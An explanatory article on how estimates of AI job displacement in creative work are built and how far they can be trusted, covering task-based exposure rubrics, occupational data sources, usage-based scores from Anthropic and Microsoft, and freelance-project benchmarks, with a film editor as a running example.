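# Estimating how many creative jobs AI will displace: how exposure measures are built and how far they can be trusted

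## What an estimate of AI job displacement measures

AI job displacement is the loss of a job, or of paid work, because an AI system now does what the worker did. Economists, government agencies and consultants have tried to estimate its size since the 2010s, and generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video, has prompted many new estimates. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that most of the evidence was forward-looking. Researchers had compared what AI can do with descriptions of what people do at work and inferred which jobs it would affect.

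Estimates of AI job displacement can differ widely. One figure cited for the whole US workforce is about 1.4 percent, while another, for US film, television and animation, is 21.4 percent. The larger figure comes from CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), which surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers about the next three years. It counts the payroll jobs in that one industry that they expected AI to merge, replace or eliminate. National estimates cover every industry and usually start from lists of tasks, with a judgement about which of them AI could do. Comparing the two figures requires knowing what each one counts, so the gap alone doesn't show that film work is some fifteen times as endangered as work in general.

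### One film editor

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as synchronising sound to picture for an editor who cuts documentaries at a production company. Her occupation, film and video editors, is the group of jobs with similar tasks, whoever the employer is. Her industry, motion picture production, is the group of employers with similar products, and it includes all their staff, accountants as well as directors. If she leaves to cut commercials at an advertising agency, she changes industry but not occupation.

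Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. Most exposure scores lump together automation, where software could do a task alone, such as matching a film's sound to its picture, and augmentation, where it could help with a task, such as by proposing a rough cut that a film editor then reworks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) also makes no distinction between them. It combines five earlier scores to sort 831 occupations into four groups, in which "very high" means high compared with other occupations. The Bureau says that a category is not a forecast of employment or wages, or an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers will be replaced.

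Researchers measure exposure in two ways. Potential exposure is based on a judgement of what AI can do. Observed exposure is based on records of what people use AI for, mostly chatbot requests that researchers match to work tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that these records do not directly show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. An editor and a film student who type the same request look the same in the data. The two measures can also rank the same job very differently. A review by Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that several clerical and office occupations score high on potential exposure but low on current use.

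The editor is displaced only if she loses her job, or some of her paid work, because AI now does it. A high exposure score is equally compatible with that, with her keeping the job and finishing films faster, and with her retraining to do the same job with other tools. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no general agreement on what a high score means for the worker, even though exposure is the most widely used measure in the field.

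### The records underneath

Most estimates use task lists from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. Few other countries have such a detailed database, so researchers elsewhere often apply the American lists to their own workforces, even though an IT developer in India may do quite different work from one in the United States.

The editor's entry, O*NET OnLine's *Film and Video Editors*, has 22 tasks. Some are narrow and mechanical, like trimming segments to a specified length, verifying time codes, or marking the frame where a sound begins. Others involve taste or other people, such as selecting the most effective shots of a scene, supervising those who assemble the film, or discussing with producers and directors how to heighten the drama. My Next Move's *Data sources for Film & Video Editors*, a page on O*NET's sister site for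 job seekers, dates the task statements to 2020, before generative AI came into use in editing. They still mention videotape, and none involves generating footage with AI or checking the results.

Two classification systems connect such lists to numbers of people. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) sorts jobs by the work done in them, so film and video editors have the code 27-4032 whether they work for a studio, a television station or a bank. The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) sorts employers by what they produce. Its code 5121, for the motion picture and video industries, includes cinemas. In February 2026, film and video production had 185,200 jobs and exhibition, mostly cinemas, had 116,900, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's page for the broader group that also includes sound recording lists projectionists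 in the same table as producers and directors.

An occupation can span many industries, and an industry can employ many occupations. The official table of occupations by industry covers about 800 occupations and about 300 industries, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Film editors, for example, work in many industries. Of the 29,240 whom the Bureau found on payrolls in May 2023, 14,790 worked in the motion picture and video industries, 2,370 in streaming, social networks and similar media, and 2,220 in advertising and public relations. Within the film industry, editors held only 3.66 percent of the jobs. A score for film editors is therefore a poor substitute for a score for the film industry, and vice versa.

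That count of 29,240 leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Film and Video Editors and Camera Operators*, which draws on the agency's employment projections, gives 43,500 editors for 2024, of whom 29 percent worked for themselves. Excluding them leaves about 30,900, close to the previous year's payroll count. The 2024 total is almost 50 percent higher than that payroll count mainly because it includes freelancers.

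Five federal counts turn up again and again in estimates of this kind:

| Count | What it counts | The self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and wages by occupation, from employers | Left out |
| Employment Projections | Jobs by occupation and industry | Included |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Payroll jobs and wages by industry | Left out |
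| Current Population Survey | People, from a sample of households | Included |
| Industry productivity series | Jobs by industry | Included if unincorporated |

A data source can include creative workers and still count them poorly. CVL Economics considers the Current Population Survey's sample too small for detailed analysis and its coverage of second incomes too thin. An editor who teaches during the week and cuts music videos at weekends has such a second income. The productivity series, which appears as *Employment for Information* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counts jobs rather than people, so a person who works for two employers counts twice. Payroll data also have a gap that matters more for displacement, because they don't record the loss when a freelance editor loses half her commissions to an AI tool.

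### From tasks to a number of jobs

An estimate starts with a score for every task in these records. Suppose a rater goes through the editor's 22 tasks and judges that AI could do, or greatly speed up, nine of them (an invented number, for illustration). The estimator then averages the task scores into a score for the occupation. If every task has the same weight, the editor's occupation is 41 percent exposed. O*NET also has ratings of how important each task is, and a researcher who uses them as weights will get a different percentage from the same judgements.

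The estimator next chooses a cut-off, the score above which an occupation counts as exposed. Film editors count as exposed at a cut-off of 40 percent but not at 50 percent. When occupations are weighted by employment, the lower cut-off adds all 43,500 editors to the national total, including those who spend their days in meetings with directors, while the higher one adds none. If the estimator uses the payroll survey, the lower cut-off adds 29,240 editors instead. These results differ because of the choice of cut-off and employment data, not because of any change in AI or editing.

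So far, the estimate describes current jobs and what AI can do. Estimating job losses requires two more assumptions, one about adoption (how many employers will use AI for these tasks, and how soon) and one about demand (how much more film and video customers will buy if it gets cheaper to make). Neither is in O*NET. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure scores are not linked to wages, prices or the cost of investment, and don't indicate how likely adoption is.

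They also raise a problem that better assumptions would not fix. The scores assume that people will keep working as they do now, but important technologies tend to change how people work. If a generator delivers every shot at exactly the right length, the editor no longer needs to trim, even though no AI has taken over the trimming. A score for the task of trimming would not have predicted that change.

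### Four percentages that headlines confuse

An invented company shows how much the outputs of this procedure can differ. It employs 30 editors at $100,000 a year and 70 stage crew members at $50,000. AI could do or speed up 60 percent of the editors' tasks and 10 percent of the crew members'.

The share of tasks exposed, averaged over all 100 workers, is 25 percent. The share of wages exposed is 33 percent, because the workers with exposed tasks earn more. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that recent AI exposure scores rise with an occupation's median wage, so the share of wages exposed is probably higher than the share of tasks in the real economy too. The share of jobs with more than half their tasks exposed is 30 percent, all of them editors' jobs. Raising the cut-off to 70 percent reduces that share to zero.

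The same data cannot show what share of jobs will be lost. Suppose the company adopts AI for its editors only, and it halves the time their exposed tasks take. If all tasks take equally long, that saves 30 percent of the editors' hours, so the company can make the same number of films with nine fewer editors, or 9 percent of its staff. But suppose cheaper editing brings in a fifth more films. The company then needs about 25 editors, five fewer than before, and 84 crew, fourteen more, so about five editors lose their jobs while its total staff grows. A newspaper could report that 25, 33, 30, 9 or 5 percent of this company's jobs are "at risk from AI", and have a calculation to support each figure.

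Published figures often count the jobs above a cut-off. SHRM's *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, from the American association of human resources professionals, estimates that at least half the tasks are automated in 15.1 percent of US employment, or 23.2 million jobs. It also finds that 63.3 percent of US jobs have at least one nontechnical barrier that would prevent displacement, and it expects jobs to change far more often than they disappear. It does not predict that the 23.2 million jobs are about to disappear. A study cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues puts 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries, and 0.4 percent in low-income ones, in a category of high potential for substitution. The two studies use different cut-offs and measure different things, so their figures don't show that Americans are three times as exposed as workers in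 other high-income countries.

### The economists' model of tasks

Most of this work is based on the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise it, production consists of tasks that must all be completed (a film needs both a picture cut and a soundtrack), and for each task a firm picks whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. When AI improves or gets cheaper, some tasks pass from workers to machines, and the firm needs fewer people for them. But lower costs also let the firm sell more, which raises the need for workers in the remaining tasks, and new tasks appear that only people can do at first. Employment may rise or fall, depending on which effects are stronger. The worst case for workers is known as "so-so automation", where the machine is only slightly better or cheaper than the person, so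 it replaces the worker but saves too little to create much work elsewhere. In its basic form, the model compares the economy before and after the change and assumes that displaced workers move straight into other work, perhaps at lower pay. It therefore leaves out the months that real workers may spend unemployed.

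## Scoring tasks by what AI could do

The most famous estimate of potential exposure scored whole occupations rather than tasks. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, assessed which of 702 US occupations computers could take over. With help from machine-learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt sure about. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine job characteristics from O*NET, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to give every occupation a probability of automation. They counted a probability above 70 percent as high risk, and the occupations above that threshold accounted for 47 percent of US employment.

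Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, describe the enormous media attention that followed, though they misquote the result as 47 percent of occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise with individual workers instead of occupations, using a survey in which people reported what they did at work. They estimated that about 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

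*Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) attributes the gap to the unit of analysis. If Frey and Osborne's model gives bookkeeping a 90 percent probability of automation, then all of the bookkeepers in a group of 100 count as high risk. But some of them spend the day keying in invoices, while others explain accounts to clients or train new colleagues. If each were scored separately, perhaps only 20 would count as high risk. Separate scores also move a few workers in "safe" occupations into the high-risk group, because their own work is very routine. The total fell because most people's jobs include something that is hard to automate. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* points out that technology has dramatically changed what secretaries and software engineers do without fully automating either occupation.

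Arntz and her colleagues improved the counting but still relied on the 2013 expert labels for what computers could do.

### Abilities and patents

Later researchers looked for evidence about the technology itself. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from progress in AI applications such as image recognition and translation. They paid online gig workers to say which human abilities each application was related to. They then multiplied these answers by O*NET's ratings of how much each occupation depends on those abilities, which gave every occupation a score. An improvement in image recognition therefore raises the score of any job that depends on eyesight, such as film editing, even if nobody has built a tool for that job.

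Michael Webb's 2019 index compares the text of patents with the text of job tasks, as described in Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). An occupation scores high when its task descriptions resemble those of patented inventions. Webb scored AI, ordinary software and robots separately. His main finding was that AI, unlike earlier automation, was aimed at high-skilled work and might therefore reduce wage inequality, except at the very top. Patents record real inventions, but a patent doesn't prove that an invention works well enough to use, and the index leaves out tools that nobody patents.

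Felten's and Webb's indexes show which occupations are more exposed to AI than others, but not what share of jobs or tasks AI could do. Felten's scores run from about 1.4 to 6.5 in one compilation, and Webb's are percentiles.

The measures also rank occupations differently. Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and Felten's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared these and several other measures and found that, on average, one score explained about 11 percent of the variation in another. Some pairs were negatively correlated. Some of this disagreement is expected because the comparison also includes measures of robots and routine manual work. Still, before 2023, whether an occupation counted as "exposed" depended largely on the index used.

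### Halving the time a task takes

The dominant approach dates from 2018, when Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock drew up a rubric for judging whether machine learning suited a piece of work. Rock and three researchers from OpenAI later wrote a new rubric for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their paper, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), applied it to O*NET's 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.

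Under this rubric, a task is exposed if access to the AI would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

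Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop, the usual software for the job, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. That model handled only text, took in at most 2,000 words of context, and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. The raters then put each task into one of four classes:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model would not halve the time, or quality would fall. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, belong here.
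- **E1, direct exposure.** The chatbot alone would halve the time, as it might for translating, summarising or rewriting a text.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The chatbot alone would not be enough, but a rater can easily imagine software built on it that would be, such as a tool that searches a company's own files.
- **E3, exposure with images.** The model would halve the time if it came with a system that could view, caption and create images. This imagined system could not take in video.

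In their results, Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 into E2 and calculate three scores for each occupation. Alpha, the lowest, is the share of tasks in E1. Zeta, the highest, is the share in E1 or E2. Beta, their preferred score, counts an E2 task as half exposed because someone still has to pay to build and install the software.

By human ratings, only 3 percent of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone. That share rises to about 19 percent when software is counted at half weight and up to 49 percent when it is counted in full. The version published in *Science* in 2024, also titled *GPTs are GPTs*, gives a similar range, from 1.8 percent of jobs for the model alone to just over 46 percent with software. Most of the larger figure therefore depends on tools that raters had to imagine, which makes it partly a forecast. Asking raters to imagine them was reasonable,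 since companies later built many such tools.

Jobs that consist mostly of writing scored near the top. Human raters put writers and authors at 82.5 percent on beta and 100 percent on zeta. Poets, lyricists and creative writers scored 68.8 percent on alpha, the third highest of any occupation. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, among them dishwashers, stonemasons and athletes.

### How well the raters agreed

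The researchers applied the rubric themselves, along with contractors who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also applied a slightly different version of the rubric. The researchers had adjusted that version until GPT-4's answers came closer to a sample of their own, so some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters resulted from that adjustment.

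Humans and GPT-4 gave the same answer for 80.8 percent of tasks when judging whether the chatbot alone could halve the time a task takes. Much of that agreement could be chance, because each said yes to only about 15 percent of tasks. Two raters who said yes that often, but at random, would agree about 75 percent of the time, mostly by both saying no. The correlation between their answers was a weak 0.22. These figures imply that both said yes to about 5 percent of all tasks, which is roughly a fifth of the tasks that at least one of them considered directly exposed.

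GPT-4 and the human raters did much better relative to chance once added software counted. They agreed 82.1 percent of the time, where chance alone would give about 50 percent, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65. Agreement was also much closer for whole occupations, because an occupation has about 19 tasks on average and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. An occupation's score is therefore more dependable than the score of any one of its tasks. Averaging can't remove a bias in one direction, though. On zeta, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the humans rated 15 that way.

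Eloundou and colleagues noticed that raters tended to have trouble with tasks like meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits. Raters also had trouble with tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement, and with tasks that existing software already did well.

### Six tasks of a film editor

Most of these difficulties arise in rating film editing. The table shows how a cautious rater and a generous one might apply the rubric to six of the O*NET tasks for film and video editors. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from Eloundou and colleagues.

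| Task | Cautious | Generous | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying scripts | E2 | E1 | A feature script is far longer than 2,000 words, so the chatbot needs added software. A script for a commercial fits. |
| Verifying time codes | E0 | E2 | Editing software already reads time codes, so AI may add nothing. But the rubric's own examples put restaurant bookings in E2, although booking software exists. |
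| Marking the frame where a sound begins | E0 | E2 | The model handles only text. Added software could transcribe the speech and time each word. |
| Selecting the most effective shots of a scene | E0 | E2 | The imagined system can't watch video. It could look at stills and read a transcript, which may be enough for an interview but not for a chase. |
| Discussing with producers and directors how to heighten the drama | E0 | E2 | Tasks with much human interaction belong in E0. But the rubric's examples put negotiating a contract in E2. |
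| Supervising those who assemble the film | E0 | E0 | Both raters see a job of managing people. |

If all six tasks have equal weight, the cautious rater's scores are 8 percent on beta and 17 percent on zeta, while the generous rater's are 50 and 83 percent. Both raters followed the rubric and could defend every answer. Raters who knew the trade would settle some of these disputes, for example by noting how little time anyone now spends on time codes. They might still disagree about the shots, because documentary and action editors choose them differently.

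The rubric's exclusion of video matters most for this occupation. Editors work with moving pictures and sound, and the system the rubric describes could process neither. Some systems can now process both, so a rater today would have much less reason to choose E0 for marking sounds or selecting shots.

### The automation scale, T0 to T4

Like most exposure scores, the halving rubric lumps automation together with augmentation. Eloundou and colleagues therefore also rated tasks on a separate scale, for how much of the task AI could complete at high quality. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, sets out its levels and the number that goes with each:

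| Level | Share of the task AI could complete | Numeric score |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | 0 |
| T1 | Up to 50 percent | 0.25 |
| T2 | 50 to 90 percent | 0.5 |
| T3 | 90 to 99 percent | 0.75 |
| T4 | All of it | 1 |

The numeric scores are easy to misread because they rise in equal steps and the ranges do not. A T2 task scores 0.5, but the middle of its range is 70 percent. According to Arnon, the economist Daron Acemoglu took the 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task, so he left T2 tasks out of his count of exposed work, whereas Arnon includes them. Making a rough cut would probably be a T2 task, so an editor's exposure could depend heavily on whether T2 tasks are counted.

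Arnon calculates that AI could do all of the work in about 1 percent of US jobs and 90 to 99 percent of it in more than a quarter of them. He puts exposure at 45.8 percent of tasks for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations as a group, compared with 75.5 percent for office and administrative support and 8.9 percent for construction. The arts group includes dancers and athletes as well as film editors and graphic designers, so its average is a poor guide to any one occupation.

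### Raters who don't know the job

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. The raters often did not see which occupation they were rating. To save work, the researchers had them label O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", general descriptions that many occupations share, and then applied those labels to tasks. One activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier who cashes gamblers' cheques in person and an online merchant who e-mails delivery confirmations, so one label can't be right for both. The researchers collected extra labels where humans and GPT-4 disagreed strongly, but this would not catch errors that both made.

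One remedy is to ask the people who do the work. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses an index from the International Labour Organization that does this in part. The organization's researchers asked 1,640 workers about the automation potential of 2,861 tasks, drawn from a Polish list of almost 30,000. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on them predicted scores for the remaining tasks, about nine in ten of the total. Workers know things about their jobs that task descriptions leave out, but they may know less about what AI can do, and they have a stake in the answer, which is one reason to have experts check their responses.

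A more fundamental problem is that task descriptions may omit things competent work depends on, such as an editor's sense of when a director is about to change her mind. A better panel of raters would not fix this. Eloundou and colleagues concede that most of their exposure analysis would be invalid if task lists misrepresent how people actually work.

### Scores that age

Every potential-exposure score depends on the particular technology the rater had in mind. Frey and Osborne's experts were thinking of the machine learning and robots of 2013. Eloundou and colleagues' raters pictured a chatbot with a 2,000-word limit. Anyone who uses their scores today is relying on judgements about AI that is several generations old.

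In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on thousands of text-based O*NET tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of the best models' work that was acceptable without any editing rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The models of 2023 could already attempt these text tasks. The change is more fundamental for video and voice, which the 2023 rubric ruled out altogether. Its scores probably understate the exposure of editors, voice actors and animators more than that of novelists, so for creative work even the ranking of occupations is out of date.

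Schaal tried to avoid the problem by scoring lasting traits of a task. An AI model rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four of them: how much training data exists for the task, how much it depends on tacit knowledge (what people know but can't easily put into words), how much people differ in their ability to do it, and how far the human brain outperforms artificial networks at that type of work. The last two are based on the idea that evolution has made nearly everyone good at seeing and moving, which are hard for machines, but not at mathematics. Management and scientific occupations were rated the most exposed, and maintenance and construction the least.

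The resulting scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which Schaal takes as support for using AI as a rater. The correlation does show that the ratings don't depend much on the exact wording of the instructions. But when AI models do the rating in both studies, they may share misconceptions about a job, which their agreement would not reveal. The four traits are also slightly less permanent than they sound. For example, the training data for film editing can grow if studios license their footage and project files.

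Gupta and Kumar re-scored occupations for AI agents, systems that receive a goal, choose their own tools and work through many steps without handing back to a person. They argue that older scores treat each task as separate and assume a person will always be there to connect them, while an agent can do the connecting too. For each task, they multiply four numbers:

- the task's importance in the occupation
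- AI's ability to do it, estimated from benchmark tests
- how much of it an agent could do without human help
- the rate at which employers in the region will have adopted agents by a given year

They then add up the results for each occupation. They find that 93.2 percent of the 236 occupations they studied will reach at least "moderate" displacement risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

The argument about agents is serious, but the number depends heavily on the fourth factor, which makes it as much a forecast of adoption as a measure of exposure. The adoption curves that Gupta and Kumar assume raise this factor for San Francisco from about 0.60 in 2025 to 0.91 in 2030. That increases every score there by half, with no change in what AI can do. The same job also scores about a third higher in San Francisco than in New York.

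The third factor depends on keywords. A task loses 25 percent if its description includes a word like "negotiate" or "counsel", and 40 percent for "physically" or "on-site". Gupta and Kumar admit that this misses plenty of human contact described in other words. For example, O*NET uses "confer" to describe a film editor's talks with directors. That word was not on the original list, so those talks would have counted as something an agent could handle alone. The study did not score film work, though, because it covers no arts or media occupations.

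OpenAI no longer relies on its researchers' original measure alone. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, which covers more than 900 occupations, calls exposure alone "too blunt a measure" for predicting which jobs face disruption soon. It puts 18 percent of US jobs at relatively higher short-term risk of automation, compared with the 46 percent with mostly exposed tasks in the *Science* paper.

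### Counting hours instead of tasks

A list of tasks also doesn't show how long each one takes. If an editor spends half her week choosing shots and ten minutes checking time codes, each still counts as one task out of 22. Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O*NET designates as "core" twice the weight of the others, but a core task can be quick. They noticed the problem when barbers came out with fairly high exposure.

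Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated the missing hours for nearly 18,000 tasks. Their method splits the time a task takes up into how often a worker does it and how long it lasts each time. O*NET has survey data on the first, in broad bands such as "daily" or "hourly or more", which the researchers converted into times per day. No public dataset has the second. They therefore had a language model compare an occupation's tasks in pairs and say which takes longer on a single occasion. Finally, they calculated durations that fit those rankings and also add up, across all the tasks, to a normal working day:

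frequency of task 1 × its duration + frequency of task 2 × its duration + … = one working day

Suppose the film editor verifies time codes seven times a day, for two minutes each time, and selects shots once a day, for four hours. In an eight-hour day, the time codes take up 3 percent of her time and the shots 50 percent. If AI could do only one of these tasks, counting tasks would put her exposure at 4.5 percent whichever task it was, which is too high for the time codes and far too low for the shots.

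Real occupations show differences of this size. Under the weights of Eloundou and colleagues, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, such as keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these take up only 16 percent of the therapist's working time. Across all occupations, counting hours lowers exposure for most but raises it for those that were already the most exposed. It also replaces 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of the list, where clerical jobs give way to analytical ones. (For this comparison the researchers re-scored the tasks with a newer prompt, so their starting list is not identical to the one from 2023.)

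These time shares are also estimates. Nobody timed the work, and the rankings come from a language model, although the researchers checked their results against answers from workers in several occupations. The method also assumes that how often people do a task is unrelated to how long it takes. That is doubtful for an editor, who may review the same scene many times quickly or once at length. Still, an explicit guess about hours is easier to check than the assumption that every task takes equally long, and a production company with timesheets could replace the guess with its own records.

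## Scoring tasks by what AI is used for and by trials on real work

A company that runs a chatbot can see what people ask it to do, so it doesn't need raters to guess what AI could do. Anthropic and Microsoft have both used these records to score occupations, in much the same way. If a film editor asks a chatbot to tidy up her notes for a director, a language model reads the conversation and matches it to an entry in O*NET. The researchers then calculate how often each kind of work appears in the records and average the results for every occupation that includes it. Other researchers have tested AI agents on projects that clients once paid people to do, and asked human judges whether the work was good enough.

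### What people bring to Claude

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). The measure draws on conversations on Claude's website and on requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically. A task counts as covered only if it appears often enough in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as exposed, either to a chatbot alone or to one with added software.

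The way people use Claude for a task determines its weight. Automation counts in full and augmentation counts half. Anthropic then averages the tasks by the share of working time that each takes up:

observed exposure = time share of task 1 × its weight + time share of task 2 × its weight + …

Suppose film editors spend 10 percent of their time writing notes with Claude's help and 5 percent on transcripts that Claude now produces by itself. If Claude covers nothing else they do, the occupation's observed exposure is 10 percent (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1).

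Computer programmers score highest in Anthropic's results, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, observed exposure is 33 percent, while potential exposure by the 2023 ratings is 94 percent. Anthropic expects this gap to close as AI improves and more employers adopt it. But part of the gap may exist only because people use rival chatbots or specialised programs for this work, and Anthropic's records don't include that use.

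That problem is likely to be serious for film, because an editor who generates a missing shot with another company's video model does not appear in the data. Observed exposure also counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, and their rubric left out video. A video task that scored E0 for that reason currently adds nothing to observed exposure, however often editors use Claude for it.

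Anthropic checked the measure against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of occupational growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, an occupation's projected growth is 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. This is mildly encouraging, but the projections may also be wrong.

### Microsoft's applicability score

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. About half were a random sample. The rest were conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the researchers used only to measure satisfaction.

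They used O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which many occupations share, instead of its narrow tasks. They classified each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what the chatbot did. If a film editor asks why her sound has drifted out of sync, her goal might be to edit a recording, while the chatbot's action is to give technical advice. The conversation can therefore raise film editing's score for user goals and technical support's score for chatbot actions. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's goals and the chatbot's actions had no activity in common.

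Each occupation's score is a sum over its work activities:

score = sum of (*w* × *c* × *s*), for activities that make up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use

*w* is the activity's importance in the occupation, *c* is the share of conversations about it in which the chatbot completed the user's task, and *s* is the share in which the chatbot could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work. A language model estimated both *c* and *s*. The researchers calculate one score for user goals and another for chatbot actions, excluding physical tasks from the second, and then average the two.

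The cut-off of 0.05 percent has a large effect on scores. Suppose an occupation consists of two equally important activities, discussing a production and cutting footage, and *c* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5 for both. If only the discussions pass the cut-off, the score is 0.20. If cutting footage then rises from 0.04 to 0.06 percent of Copilot use, the score doubles to 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the cut-off to spread occupations out as much as possible. A score of 0.38 does not mean that AI can do 38 percent of a job, and they caution that comparisons between occupations mean more than the scores themselves.

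The results for creative work vary widely between groups of occupations:

| Group | Examples | Score | Rank among 94 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | Writers, journalists, translators | 0.38 | 1 |
| Art and design workers | Animators, graphic designers | 0.20 | 32 |
| Media and communication equipment workers | Film editors, camera operators, sound technicians | 0.18 | 37 |
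| Entertainers, performers and athletes | Actors, musicians, directors | 0.16 | 45 |

People who work with words therefore rank first in the whole economy, while those who work with pictures and sound rank in the upper middle. In media occupations the chatbot tends to do the work itself, whereas in food preparation, for example, it tends to assist a person.

Some of the other rankings are odd. Baggage porters and concierges (0.30) and animal care workers (0.24) score higher than animators and film editors. This is probably because people mostly ask Copilot for information and explanations, which porters and concierges spend much of their day providing. Copilot also did poorly at generating images, which lowers the scores for visual work. A dedicated image generator might have produced a different ranking.

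The matching is also uncertain. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. They agreed with one another at about 0.5 and with the language model at about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judgements of how much of an activity the chatbot could handle were even less consistent, and on users' goals the model agreed with one of the three researchers no better than chance.

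Scores based on use can rise even if AI doesn't improve. Three-quarters of activity in the Copilot data was made up of 20 kinds of user goal in the first month and 28 in the last. This growing variety pushed more activities over the cut-off and was the main reason scores rose over the nine months. Tomlinson and colleagues think the variety probably grew because the chatbot's mix of users changed.

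### Who the records leave out

Each set of records covers one company's customers. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use ChatGPT for writing more than they use Copilot for it, while Claude's users lean towards coding and mathematics. Microsoft's score reduces this bias by treating every activity above the cut-off alike, but this method still misses activities for which a company's customers never use its AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds that early adopters may be overrepresented in both sets of users.

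Another problem is that Copilot's sample, which comes from a free consumer product, mixes personal requests with professional ones. Anthropic keeps only work-related use, which reduces the problem.

Some workers also hide their use of AI from employers or clients. A chatbot's records still include their requests, but not their occupation. Researchers can ask for the occupation in a survey, but an editor who hides her use of AI from a client may also hide it from an interviewer.

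Worker surveys cover every brand of AI tool and include people who use none. They can therefore measure the share of people who use AI, which no single company's records can do because they leave out non-users. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in which nearly 40 percent of Americans reported using generative AI in late 2024. But a general survey can include too few people from a small occupation. Film editors hold about one in 5,000 US payroll jobs, so a representative survey of 5,000 employees would include roughly one of them. General surveys can correct national estimates, but researchers studying a single creative occupation must use biased company records or run a special survey.

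### Paying an AI to do a freelancer's job

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 complete projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes a written brief, any files the work requires, and what the freelancer delivered. On average, the projects had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design and audio are among the most common types. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, made to match a voice-over the client supplies.

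Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects. Its share by value was lower, at $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, because it succeeded on cheaper projects.

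The best rate has since risen fast, from about 4 percent in February 2026 to 15.8 percent in July, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for Claude Fable 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had reached 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

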